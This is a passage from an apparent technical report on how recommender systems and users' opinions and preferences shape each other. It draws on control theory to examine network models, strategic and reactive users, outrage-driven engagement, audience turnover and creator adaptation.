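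Their follow-up, from September 2026, stays within the safe region. The best policy generally bases each person's recommendation on the opinions of everybody in the network, which would be unworkable on a large platform. Mariano and Frasca therefore design policies that use only the opinions of a user's own group and of groups directly connected to it. They first design how recommendations respond to those opinions. They then calculate where opinions should settle and add a constant correction that takes them there. Opinions therefore settle at the same values as under the best policy, and differ only in how they get there.

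Mariano and Frasca tested the local policies on a simulated network of 20 users in four communities, with three topics. They set the engagement weight to 0.6, far below the limit of about 2.9 that the condition gives for their other weights. All the local policies produced the intended opinions. The simulation doesn't test how well the policies would work on people who respond differently from the model. The limitations they list also include unpredictable outside events, a finite set of things to recommend, opinions confined to a scale, and users who respond randomly or nonlinearly.

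### Controllers that know less

Sprenger and colleagues avoid runaway opinions by keeping both opinions and recommendations between 0 and 1. Their recommender shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does, chosen to be close to all users' opinions at once. They assume that it measures every opinion exactly instead of working from clicks, and justify this by saying that a platform could estimate opinions from clicks and comments.

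They compare two controllers. The simpler one uses no information about the network and always recommends the current average opinion. This has the same effect as giving every user a little influence on every other user, so the result is another Friedkin–Johnsen network, and the same theorem shows that its opinions settle. The other controller uses a perfect model of the network and plans 50 steps ahead. Under both, every user's final opinion lies between the lowest and highest initial opinions.

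In 1,000 simulations of networks with 20 users, planning ahead always did better, but only slightly. In the sparsest networks, the recommender changed the average user's final opinion by just 0.5 per cent, but the largest change for any user was over 90 per cent. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would have had without the recommender, so the largest change may be small in absolute terms. For example, an opinion that ends up at 0.038 instead of 0.02 has shifted by 90 per cent. Even so, a small average change can clearly hide big effects on a few people.

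One of their examples shows how this could happen. Five moderate users, with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83, ignore a sixth whose opinion is fixed at 0. The five have very weak anchors. Because the recommender is designed to suit all six, the simpler controller starts at their average opinion of 0.585, just below the lowest of the moderates. As the moderates move down, the average falls and pulls them further. Through the recommender, the radical influences users who would otherwise ignore him. The controller that plans ahead accounts for the radical's fixed opinion and brings the others closer to him. Its long-run cost is 57 per cent lower than the simpler controller's, and it shifts opinions by 24.9 per cent more on average.

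Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed a recommender that uses clicks once it is running. It balances a high click rate against keeping the number of opinions beyond ±0.5 low. It shows each user a stance for a while, then estimates users' opinions from the click rates. Next, it estimates how each person's recommendations affect everybody else and adjusts the recommendations slightly in a way that should improve the balance.

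They prove that the recommendations end up, on average, near a point where small adjustments no longer help. How near depends on the errors in the estimates, and there could be a better compromise elsewhere. The proof requires several assumptions:

- if recommendations stay fixed, opinions quickly settle, and always at the same values
- click probabilities change smoothly with the opinion and the recommended stance
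- click rates and recommended stances together reveal a user's opinion to within a bounded error
- the recommendations vary enough to reveal who influences whom
- the noise in the estimates follows a standard statistical form.

The requirement that opinions settle before each adjustment is far from how real feeds work, since they change every few swipes. The third assumption depends on data that clicks alone can't provide. To learn how clicks relate to opinions, the recommender must first show people randomly chosen stances, wait for their opinions to settle, and ask them what they think. The simulation used 500 such trials of 100 steps each, which would take more than five years at one step an hour.

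Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the finished recommender in simulation on 15 users, about half of whom preferred extreme content and half content close to their own opinion. Compared with a version that ignored the network, it achieved about 1.3 per cent more engagement and a polarisation cost about 9.3 per cent lower. This is a modest gain for a lot of extra estimation. Each user's recommendations could affect every user's opinion, including their own, so 15 users give 225 possible effects and a million users would give a trillion. They name more efficient estimation in large networks as future work.

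### When the population looks unchanged

So far this report has described drift in individual users' preferences. Researchers and regulators may see only the distribution of opinions across a population, which can stay the same while many people change their minds.

Suppose 50 people have an opinion of 0.5 and 50 have an opinion of −0.5. If ten from each side swap opinions, the distribution is unchanged, and so are its average and polarisation. But 20 people have moved by a full point, and the average person has moved by 0.2. A recommender could cause such swaps. In the two-item loop, for instance, a recommender that learned slowly and started with a wrong estimate could pull a user from one side of neutral to the other.

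Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan studied this difference between individual ("microscopic") and population-wide ("macroscopic") effects in *The impact of recommendation systems on opinion dynamics* (2023). Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the recommender in that paper as alternating between news close to a user's beliefs and new kinds of content. It can shift individual opinions without a corresponding shift in the population's distribution.

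Population data can still set a lower limit on individual drift. If the opinions before and after are each sorted from lowest to highest and paired by rank, the average gap between the pairs is the least that people can have moved on average, because any other pairing would need at least as much movement. For example, if the whole distribution has shifted up by 0.2, people must have moved by at least 0.2 on average. If the gap is zero, as in the example of the swaps, the comparison can't show how much individuals have moved. Measuring that requires following the same people over time.

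The distribution can also appear to improve because of drift. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users’ Opinion Dynamics*, Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users of an endlessly scrolling feed over 1,000 steps. The 21 items were evenly spaced from −1 to 1. At each step a user saw an item and could like, dislike or ignore it. The longer they watched, the more it changed their opinion. The recommender combined what each user had liked or watched before with what was popular overall. Users had no friends in this model and influenced one another only by making items popular.

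In the simulation described in detail, an item at 0.1 went viral, receiving over 100,000 more likes than any other out of 500,000 recommendations. From about step 800 the recommender showed it to everybody, and by the end opinions had gathered between 0 and 0.2. By most measures, polarisation had fallen. But a user who started at −0.8 and joined the others had moved by at least 0.8, much further than the recommender moved anyone in the single-user news model with an anchor of 0.30.

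Viral items consistently reduced polarisation, and they were always neutral or nearly so. Items near the middle may go viral because people on both sides like them, although this would depend on where users start. Davidson and Ye expect that an extreme item would radicalise users if it went viral, but no extreme item did so in their simulations. They also found that the recommender did not make an already polarised population more polarised, and that a wider range of content did little to change opinions. When the range was narrow, offering neutral content brought users' opinions closer together. They have not yet compared the model with data from a real platform.

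## Users who change their behaviour in response to the recommender

In the models so far, users respond to content by fixed rules and never notice that the feed adapts to their clicks or that their opinions are changing. Real users sometimes notice and change their behaviour, perhaps by clicking less or by clicking on something to see more of it later. Such users have a goal and a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that serve the goal. They are therefore both the plant and a second controller, because they act on the recommender while it acts on them.

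A stability result for a fixed user may fail when users respond to the recommender, because the calculation treats the functions f and g, which describe the user, as fixed. If a platform lowers its exploitation parameter to bring the loop gain below 1, its users may start clicking differently, and the gain may not be what the platform calculated. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, describes the general difficulty. Any stable end point is at least locally optimal when one agent learns alone, but there is no similar guarantee when several agents learn and each one's results depend on the others.

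### A user who clicks less when their opinion moves

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model users who limit their clicks to protect their opinions. At each step, a user clicks on the recommended item with some probability. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average, as in the network models, with weight α on the anchor, β on the average opinion of friends and 1 − α − β on the recommended stance. Without a click, the recommendation gets no weight, and the other two weights are scaled up proportionally to sum to 1. If the new opinion is at least δ away from the anchor, the user divides the click probability by κ, a number greater than 1, and never raises it again.

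Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's click probability tends to zero if always clicking would eventually take the user's opinion more than δ from the anchor. The proof covers the case where only one user is reactive, that user has no influence on anyone else, and everyone else clicks on everything. As long as the probability stays above some positive value, the user will repeatedly, by chance, click enough times in a row to push the opinion past δ. Each such run lowers the probability, so it cannot level off above zero.

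For example, suppose that α = 0.4, β = 0.1, everyone's anchor is −1 and the platform always recommends 1. The reactive user starts with a click probability of 0.9, with δ = 0.35 and κ = 1.2. A single click moves this user's opinion far beyond the tolerance, so each click cuts the probability by a sixth. The first ten clicks take about 29 steps on average, and the next ten take about 180.

The other users settle at 0.11, which is 1.11 from their anchors at −1. The reactive user, who now rarely clicks, spends most of the time near −0.78, which is 0.22 from the anchor. Friends account for all of that shift, because they still click and still share their opinions with the user in conversation. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 users, the reactive policy also left opinions close to where social influence alone would have taken them.

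A user with little tolerance for drift may stop clicking without bringing their opinion back within that tolerance. If δ were 0.15 in the example, the influence of friends alone would keep the user's opinion more than δ from the anchor. The click probability would then fall at every step, whether or not the user had clicked, and would drop below 0.01 in about 25 steps. The opinion would still be 0.22 from the anchor.

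Whether reacting makes the user better off depends on how much they enjoy the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh define the user's utility as λ times the benefit from clicking, minus (1 − λ) times the final distance from the anchor. In the example, a user who kept clicking 90 per cent of the time would drift by 1.02 on average. Reacting reduces this drift by 0.80, but the user eventually gives up nearly all the clicks. If every click is worth 1, reacting is better in the long run when λ is below 0.47, because 0.80(1 − λ) is then more than 0.90λ. A user with a higher λ is better off continuing to click. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also show that reacting can make the user better off over as few as five steps, so its advantage does not depend on giving up the platform altogether.

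All of these proofs hold the platform's recommendations fixed. In one simulation, the platform instead tries a random stance every five steps and otherwise repeats the stance with the highest click rate so far. The reactive user then has less reason to cut back. However, the other 99 users click on everything, so the platform can't learn from their clicks which stance is best. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how a platform would adapt to many reactive users, which the paper leaves to future work.

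In the equations, a user with the same weights and no friends who always clicks drifts by 56 per cent of the distance between the anchor and the content. Content within 0.63 of the anchor would therefore never push this user past a tolerance of 0.35. This suggests that a platform that discovered the limit could keep every click while moving the user's opinion by almost 0.35.

### Clicks as messages to the recommender

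Strategic users choose their clicks to change what they see next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this with a music player they had built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, each of whom listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest neither message.

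The songs were random, so nothing participants did could change what they heard during the sessions. Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those told about listening time. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, those told about likes rated about 3 more songs than the group that received no information, and those told about listening time rated about 3 fewer. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time.

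The hint about likes may explain some of the change in behaviour, but not all of it, because the message about listening time made people use likes less without mentioning them. The messages had no clearly larger effect on people who expected recommendations. This is harder to explain, since anyone trying to train the algorithm should have cared more about how it worked if they were going to receive its suggestions. Cen and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence a recommender. The experiment is strong evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but weaker evidence that people calculate how best to steer it.

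In a survey after the experiment, about 47 per cent of participants described strategising on real platforms. This figure is rough: ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times, and the share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant had given a thumbs-up during the study to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they liked the band and wanted to hear similar ones. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that about 60 per cent took steps to influence their future feed. Twenty-eight said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that did not affect recommendations.

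*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues instead that strategic behaviour is likely to be limited, if it exists at all, because users have little reason to make the effort. This is compatible with the surveys, which asked whether people ever strategise, not how many of their clicks it affects.

### Hiding a taste to get a better feed

Even a few strategic clicks can matter when the platform knows little about the user. Haupt and colleagues model a platform that shows each new user a short trial mix of majority favourites, mainstream items and niche items, then decides what to recommend. In one version of their example, a minority user likes 90 per cent of the mainstream and niche items but none of the majority's favourites. The platform recommends niche content to anyone who watches a niche item or nothing at all during the trial. Everyone else gets the majority's favourites.

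The trial is so short that people watch about one item on average, or none. If the minority user watches whatever they like, there is a 19 per cent chance they will watch something mainstream and nothing niche, and so get a feed they dislike. They can avoid this risk by skipping mainstream items. In the model, skipping reduces their enjoyment by 0.30 during the trial and increases it by 0.35 afterwards, so they avoid content they would have enjoyed.

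Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch every niche item, even those they dislike. That does not follow in this example, because a user who skips everything else is already certain to get the niche feed. But some TikTok users in the survey described engaging with videos they didn't much like so that they would see more of that kind.

The paper also proves a more general theorem that some users will distort their behaviour if they care enough about future recommendations. When there are two groups and members of one distort their behaviour, each of them would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped. Their distortions give the platform an exaggerated picture of what the group likes, which makes it harder to recognise a member who behaves normally. The platform could address this by ignoring mainstream viewing when it chooses recommendations, and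 telling users that it does so.

Strategising can easily look like preference drift. The user in the example watches no mainstream items but enjoys them as much as ever. If this behaviour began after a change to the recommender, the preference x would be the same, and only g, which turns preference into behaviour, would have changed. A researcher who had only the viewing data might still conclude that the user's taste had narrowed.

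*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses a repeated game in which the platform commits to an algorithm and the user adapts to it. If the algorithm stays the same and the user and platform want similar things, the user's strategising can help the platform by providing cues it would otherwise miss. But because the user adapts, data gathered under one algorithm do not reliably predict what the user would do under another. In the two-item loop, for instance, the platform might not be able to use a loop gain estimated from clicks at a = 2 to predict what would happen at a = 4, even if its equations for taste were exactly right.

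Users can also strategise on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that explores little and so learns too little about a minority's tastes. If everyone rates items honestly, the majority get their favourites and the minority get popular items they dislike. The paper gives conditions under which majority users can correct this by rating the minority's favourites more highly, without making anyone's recommendations worse.

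### Stability with two learners

If we know how both sides learn, we can still work out whether they will settle. Let u be the distance of the recommendations from a joint equilibrium, and v the distance of the user's behaviour from it. Suppose that

u′ = −u + bv

v′ = −v − cu.

Without the other's influence, the user and the recommender would each return to equilibrium at the same speed. If b and c are positive, the recommender follows the user while the user backs away from the recommender. The eigenvalues of this system are −1 ± i√(bc). Their real part is −1, so disturbances die out for any positive b and c. Their imaginary part is nonzero, so the system spirals as it returns to equilibrium.

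In practice, both sides adjust in steps. If each step has size h, it multiplies the size of a disturbance by the square root of

(1 − h)² + h²bc.

This is below 1 only if h is less than 2/(1 + bc), whereas the loop would be stable for any h below 2 if either side ignored the other. With bc = 3, h must be below 0.5. At h = 0.4, a disturbance shrinks by about 8 per cent per step, while at h = 0.6 it grows by about 11 per cent. Two learners that would each settle on their own can therefore produce growing oscillations, because each responds to what the other was doing one step earlier. The platform could make the loop stable again by reducing only its own step size. If both sides take steps of 0.6 and bc is still 3, cutting the platform's to 0.4 is enough.

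Whether the loop is stable depends heavily on how the user is assumed to respond. If the user is drawn towards the recommendations, the minus sign in front of c becomes a plus and the eigenvalues become −1 ± √(bc). The loop is then unstable whenever bc exceeds 1, however small the step size h is. If the user backs away as before but adjusts at a tenth of the recommender's speed, the limit on h at bc = 3 rises from 0.5 to 2.75. A platform would therefore need to know in which direction, how strongly and how fast its users adjust.

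Watching a user and a recommender adapt to each other may not reveal how the user adapts. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines an experiment in which people used muscle signals to control a device while the software that decoded those signals adapted to them. Waggoner shows that the experiment's method recovers how the person and software behave together, but in general not how the person adapts. That may be enough to predict how the same pair will behave, but not what the person would do with a different machine.

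### People facing adaptive machines

Laboratory games offer a more direct test because the experimenter can set the person's goal. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments. In each, 20 people moved a cursor to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a hidden number, m, which a machine set to minimise its own cost function. For any h, that function was lowest at m = h.

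In one of them, the machine adjusted m at different speeds. When it held m at −0.2, the person's best position was also −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. When the machine copied the cursor almost instantly, moving the cursor changed m as well. Putting m = h into the formula for the bar gives

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096,

which is lowest at h = 0.2. As the machine sped up, the typical position shifted from about −0.2 to about 0.2, as the theory predicted. The person gained from this, since the predicted cost fell from 0.144 to 0.080.

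The learning speed did not affect where the equilibria were in the two-item loop, but here it changed the outcome because people took account of how the machine would respond. If they had only made small improvements while treating m as fixed, they would have stayed at −0.2. A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), found the same trend with speed, and also found that showing people more of how their cost varied moved the outcome back towards the Nash equilibrium.

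In another of the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine tried to predict how people would respond and chose its best reply. This benefited the participants and left the machine worse off. The machine did much better with a simpler method, in which it followed a rule m = Lh, tried slightly different values of L in successive trials, and moved L in whichever direction lowered its cost. Over ten rounds, this steered people to a position near 0, the machine's ideal outcome.

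The machine achieved this without estimating what people wanted. At L = 5/11, the terms that would make a person prefer one side or the other cancel out, so 0 is the person's best position too. Participants did about as well as the machine's rule allowed, but their predicted cost was 0.096, compared with 0.080 when the machine copied them. A platform that tests variants of its ranking rule and keeps whatever raises engagement might also steer people without modelling their preferences.

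### Why pilots were predictable

Engineers have had considerable success in modelling one group of people who adapt to machines, namely pilots. The best-known result is the crossover model of McRuer and Krendel. If Yp describes how a pilot turns errors into control movements, and Yc how the aircraft responds to those movements, then

Yp × Yc = ωc e^(−τs)/s.

The pilot and aircraft together reduce an error at a rate proportional to its size, after a delay of τ. The number ωc measures how strongly the pilot corrects. MathWorks, which includes the model in its engineering software, notes that if the aircraft's dynamics change, the pilot's response changes correspondingly. A pilot would therefore behave differently in a different aircraft, but the two together would still follow the same formula, so engineers could predict their combined behaviour better than the pilot's alone.

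The formula also implies that the loop settles only if ωc × τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. For a pilot with a 0.3-second delay, ωc must be below about 5.2 per second. A pilot who corrected more strongly than that would cause growing oscillations.

The model worked only under particular conditions. MathWorks warns that it holds only around one range of frequencies and does not apply to a sudden step in the input. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare justifies treating the pilot as linear when the input is random or when highly trained operators carry out steady tracking. The table compares these conditions with those of the cursor game and a content feed.

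| | Pilot tracking a target | Cursor game | Content feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the error small | Keep the bar short | Several goals, which can change and which the platform doesn't know |
| Task | Steady tracking in one aircraft | The same cost formula in every trial | Items and ranking models keep changing |
| Visible result | The current error | The current height of the bar | The next items, but not which click led to them |
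| Repetition | Continuous corrections | Trials of 20 or 40 seconds | A choice every few seconds, but slow changes in taste |

Knowing a person's goal matters most, because it makes it possible to predict how they will adapt. Pilots adjust to a new aircraft in whatever way keeps the error small. Someone who starts skipping cooking videos, however, may be bored with cooking, want more variety, or be trying to keep a partner's interests out of their own recommendations. They would respond differently in each case if the platform then showed fewer cooking videos.

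A feed most resembles a laboratory task in how quickly it repeats. Users make enough choices to become practised at steering their recommendations, so a model of how they click within a session might work reasonably well. There is less reason to expect this for preferences that take months to change, because nobody goes through that change hundreds of times under the same conditions. A platform could run a better test by asking volunteers to clear one topic from their feeds while it kept the ranking model fixed. It would then know their goal and could measure how they pursued it, but it would still need to check whether they behaved the same way without a set task.

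## What a fixed model of the user leaves out

Predictions can fail even for users who never think about the recommender, because the models so far make assumptions that don't hold on real platforms. Most assume that people engage with what they like, that the same people stay on the platform, and that the catalogue stays the same. Many also assume that only recommendations change what people like.

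### Engaging with what one opposes

In Rossi and colleagues' news model, readers click more on articles they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar simplification, but concede that people may also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. According to a summary by the psychology journal OBHDP (2024), Mochon and Schwartz found in six studies that information people disagreed with outraged them, which made them engage more. The effect was stronger when the topic was important or the information seemed threatening. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* reports that the data came from Twitter, Facebook and online experiments, and covered the 2020 US presidential election.

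Such engagement can reverse the sign of the feedback. In the two-item loop, let c be the strength with which engagement follows agreement. A user with c = 1 engages with items they agree with, and a user with c = −1 engages just as readily with items they oppose. A recommender that takes all engagement for liking will estimate c times the true preference, so the loop gain at neutral becomes

cγa/(α + γ).

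With α = γ = 0.15 and a = 4, the gain is 2 for the first user and −2 for the second. The first user's neutral preference is unstable, as before. The second user's neutral preference is stable at any level of exploitation, because a slight leaning towards +1 makes the recommender show more −1 items, which pull the preference back. If the recommender responded late enough, this preference could swing back and forth, as enjoyment does under satiation. With an anchor of 0.3, the first user's preference settles at 0.64 and the second's at 0.05. Random items would have led both to 0.15, so the same recommender pushes the first user further from neutral and the second closer to it.

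The reversal depends on averaging, in which every item pulls the user towards it. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, a disliked item pushes a preference away exactly as hard as the opposite item would pull it. Showing these users what enrages them therefore strengthens their leaning just as much as showing them what they agree with. A forecast needs to be right about both whether agreement raises or lowers engagement and whether opposing content attracts or repels users.

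The first sign seems to vary by topic. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based timeline would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent ones, but valued its tweets as a whole slightly more, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement may therefore be an acceptable guide to approval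 for many subjects but a poor one for politics.

What a recommender infers about a user also depends on which behaviour the platform records. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built an imitation social network and gave people two minutes with a feed balanced between left and right. Each post broke off after about 100 characters, with a "Read more" button. Across one British and three American studies, being one standard deviation further to the right raised the odds of expanding a right-wing post, relative to a left-wing one, by about 8 per cent, and nearly doubled the odds of liking or sharing one. A recommender that learned from reading would therefore infer a much weaker leaning from the same user than one that learned from likes. The gap may be smaller on real platforms, where pictures and account names often make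 a post's politics more obvious.

Replies may even go against what a user values. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the ranking promoted ran slightly against their own (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies did so only weakly for Republicans (0.06) and not at all for Democrats (−0.07).

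A few replies can outweigh many likes when a recommender ranks posts. Epstein and colleagues cite code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose 1,000 views of an agreeable post bring 30 likes and 1 reply, while 1,000 views of an infuriating one bring 3 likes and 3 replies. With a reply counting 27 times as much as a like, the agreeable post scores 57 and the infuriating one 84, although the infuriating post drew about a fifth as many reactions. Epstein and colleagues suspect that when users reply angrily, they are shown more of the posts that provoked them. They have not tested this causally, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded.

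A modeller can respond by giving each behaviour its own version of g, and a platform can ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried the second approach, re-ranking each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers. Anger, partisanship and political hostility all fell, the last two almost entirely because the new ranking showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by survey answers could therefore weaken the feedback through outrage while strengthening it through agreement. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers instead ranked down toxic posts and people who post excessively, which reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment.

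### Watching more and enjoying it less

People also engage with things they later regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating a whole bowl of crisps while hoping the host will take it away. They model the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

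The reflective self remains interested after each item with probability q. While interested, it gains v from each item on average, and every item costs it W, the value of doing something else. The expected length of a session and its net benefit are then

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those watched after it would rather have stopped. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are:

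| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, engagement would rise by half and then fall to zero. This would happen without any change in the user's tastes, and an analysis of small changes around p = 0.8 would not predict the drop. The platform could also have reached 15 items with p = 0 by raising q to about 0.93, which would have raised the benefit to 7.5. A platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone, so it could choose the wrong one even if it wanted only to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using other data, even in small amounts, to find out which kind of content a platform has.

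### A different audience with the same preferences

Departures matter for a whole population too, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. At each step, the platform has something to recommend to 40 per cent of Group 1 and 50 per cent of Group 2. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers replace them in proportion to each group's current share of users. If Group 1's share is s, its next share is on average

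0.4s + [0.6s + 0.5(1 − s)]s = s(0.9 + 0.1s).

The first term on the left counts the members who stay, and the second counts the newcomers who join them. Group 1 shrinks from 495 users to about 263 after ten steps, 112 after twenty and 43 after thirty. The nearly even split at the start has little effect on this decline. The loop gain is 0.9 when Group 1 is almost empty and 1.1 when it includes almost every user, so the group would shrink even if it began with 99 per cent of users.

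Suppose that everyone in Group 1 has a preference of −0.5, everyone in Group 2 has a preference of 0.5, and these preferences never change. Over twenty steps, the average preference on the platform rises from 0.005 to 0.39 and the variance falls by 60 per cent, because most of Group 1 leaves. A regulator who saw only these figures might mistakenly conclude that the recommender had reduced polarisation by changing people's preferences.

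Averaging only the remaining original users doesn't solve the problem. After three steps, about 32 remain in Group 1 and 63 in Group 2, and their average preference is 0.17. As with the swapped opinions, the regulator would have to follow individuals over time. Turnover can also hide real drift, for example if people leave once their preferences have changed and newcomers resemble the users who originally joined.

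Modellers can handle turnover by adding the number of active users in each group to the state. De Pasquale and colleagues do this for a recommender that plans ahead. Their recommender may show more to the less active group than immediate engagement would justify, to keep that group on the platform.

### A catalogue that follows its audience

Creators also respond to recommendations, since they need an audience. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, extend Dean and Morgenstern's model so that creators change as well as users. At each step, the recommender shows every user one creator. Users respond by biased assimilation, as before, and each creator moves towards the users who liked the work and away from those who disliked it.

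Lin and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators eventually gather into one tight cluster or two opposite ones, however many dimensions their tastes have. The theorem assumes that every creator's chance of reaching each user always stays above some fixed minimum. It also assumes a limit on how fast users change, and that creators change more slowly than users. Polarisation still occurred in simulations without these limits.

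The proof first shows that no recommendation can break up the clusters once they have formed. It then shows that, from almost any other state, some finite series of recommendations leads to them. Since every recommendation has some chance of occurring, such a series must eventually happen, but it could take a very long time. With 100 users and a minimum chance of 1 per cent for each recommendation, the proof guarantees only that a given round of recommendations has a probability of at least 10⁻²⁰⁰. Lin and colleagues leave the actual speed as an open question, so the theorem predicts that clusters will form, but not whether they would form within any platform's lifetime.

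Creators who adapt to their viewers can also help keep a user's preference in place. In the earlier map example, two items 60 degrees either side of north drew a north-pointing user away from north. Suppose the items are now creators with no other viewers, and they adapt about as fast as the user, in small steps. Both turn towards the user, and all three end up fairly close to north. The user has drifted little, but the two creators now make the same thing, so a catalogue can lose its variety without much change in anyone's preferences.

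The theorem also casts doubt on random exposure as a remedy, because its proof depends on every creator having some chance of reaching every user, and a little randomness provides that. Lin and colleagues find more promise in the common shortcut of considering only the k creators closest to each user. With n creators, this allows up to about n/k separate clusters to persist, so a platform with 100 creators and k = 10 could keep ten. Their simulations, including some based on MovieLens data, support this. However, the variety exists only across the platform, because each user still sees creators from a single cluster, which is what critics usually mean by a filter bubble.

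Creators may also leave the platform. In another example by De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has two groups of 100 users, who like a mainstream creator, and a group of 10, who prefer a niche one. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the niche creator gets 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8 per cent. Creators in this example need about 10 per cent to stay, so the niche creator almost certainly leaves. The small group then watches the mainstream creator, whose work is worth 0.2 to them, compared with 0.9 for the niche creator's. Their viewing has changed even though their taste is the same.

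De Pasquale and colleagues compare two remedies. The first, guaranteeing every creator a minimum audience, would save the niche creator but also force the platform to promote a third creator whom nobody much likes. The second avoids this by guaranteeing each creator an audience in proportion to how much users value their work. In control terms, both remedies make the catalogue part of the plant, so a designer needs to model creators as well as users.

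### Events, friends and moods

Much of what changes people's preferences happens away from the platform. Control engineers routinely deal with outside influences by adding a disturbance, w, to the equation for the state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) + w(t).

A brief disturbance has no lasting effect if the loop has only one stable equilibrium, but if there are two, it can change where the user settles. In the two-item loop at a = 5, a user with an anchor of 0.3 can settle at 0.65 or at −0.30, and the border between the two basins is at −0.12. If the recommender keeps up with changes in preference, a news event that briefly raises the preference of a user at −0.30 by 0.2 moves that user over the border, and the user continues to 0.65 even after the event fades. A user at 0.65 would need a push of nearly 0.8 in the other direction to end up at −0.30. A model without disturbances would predict that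 both users stay where they are.

A lasting change in someone's life is easier to represent as a new anchor. If the birth of a child lowered the anchor from 0.3 to 0, the user at 0.65 would settle at 0.49, even if the recommender's rule stayed the same. Anyone who used the earlier preference as the baseline would wrongly attribute the drop to the recommender.

A model needs to give friends their own states, as the network models do, because friends respond to the user. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that varied recommendations may have little effect on people who mostly talk to like-minded friends. Context can be an additional input. For example, a news platform may get more sports readers at weekends and more political readers around elections. Moods are harder to model because they change quickly and the platform can't observe them directly, but a modeller can treat them as noise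 if they are unrelated to what the platform shows. Elections probably don't meet that condition, because they increase both people's interest in politics and the supply of political posts. The equations can still describe both effects, but separating them requires suitable data.

### When there is no single preference to track

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, which raises a different difficulty. A state can easily include one number for what the impulsive self wants and another for what the reflective self wants. But if a recommender makes the impulsive self keener on celebrity gossip and the reflective self wearier of it, the person's preference has risen by one measure and fallen by the other. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about which self should count,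 and data on behaviour can't settle it.

The idea of a single preference is even harder to defend if people partly construct their preferences at the moment of choice. On this view, someone asked about an unfamiliar song forms a preference on the spot rather than recalling one, and the wording of the question and the other options influence it. In the experiment described earlier, people's ratings of songs shifted with what a recommender had supposedly predicted they would like. That result fits this view, but it also fits a settled preference with a temporary bias added.

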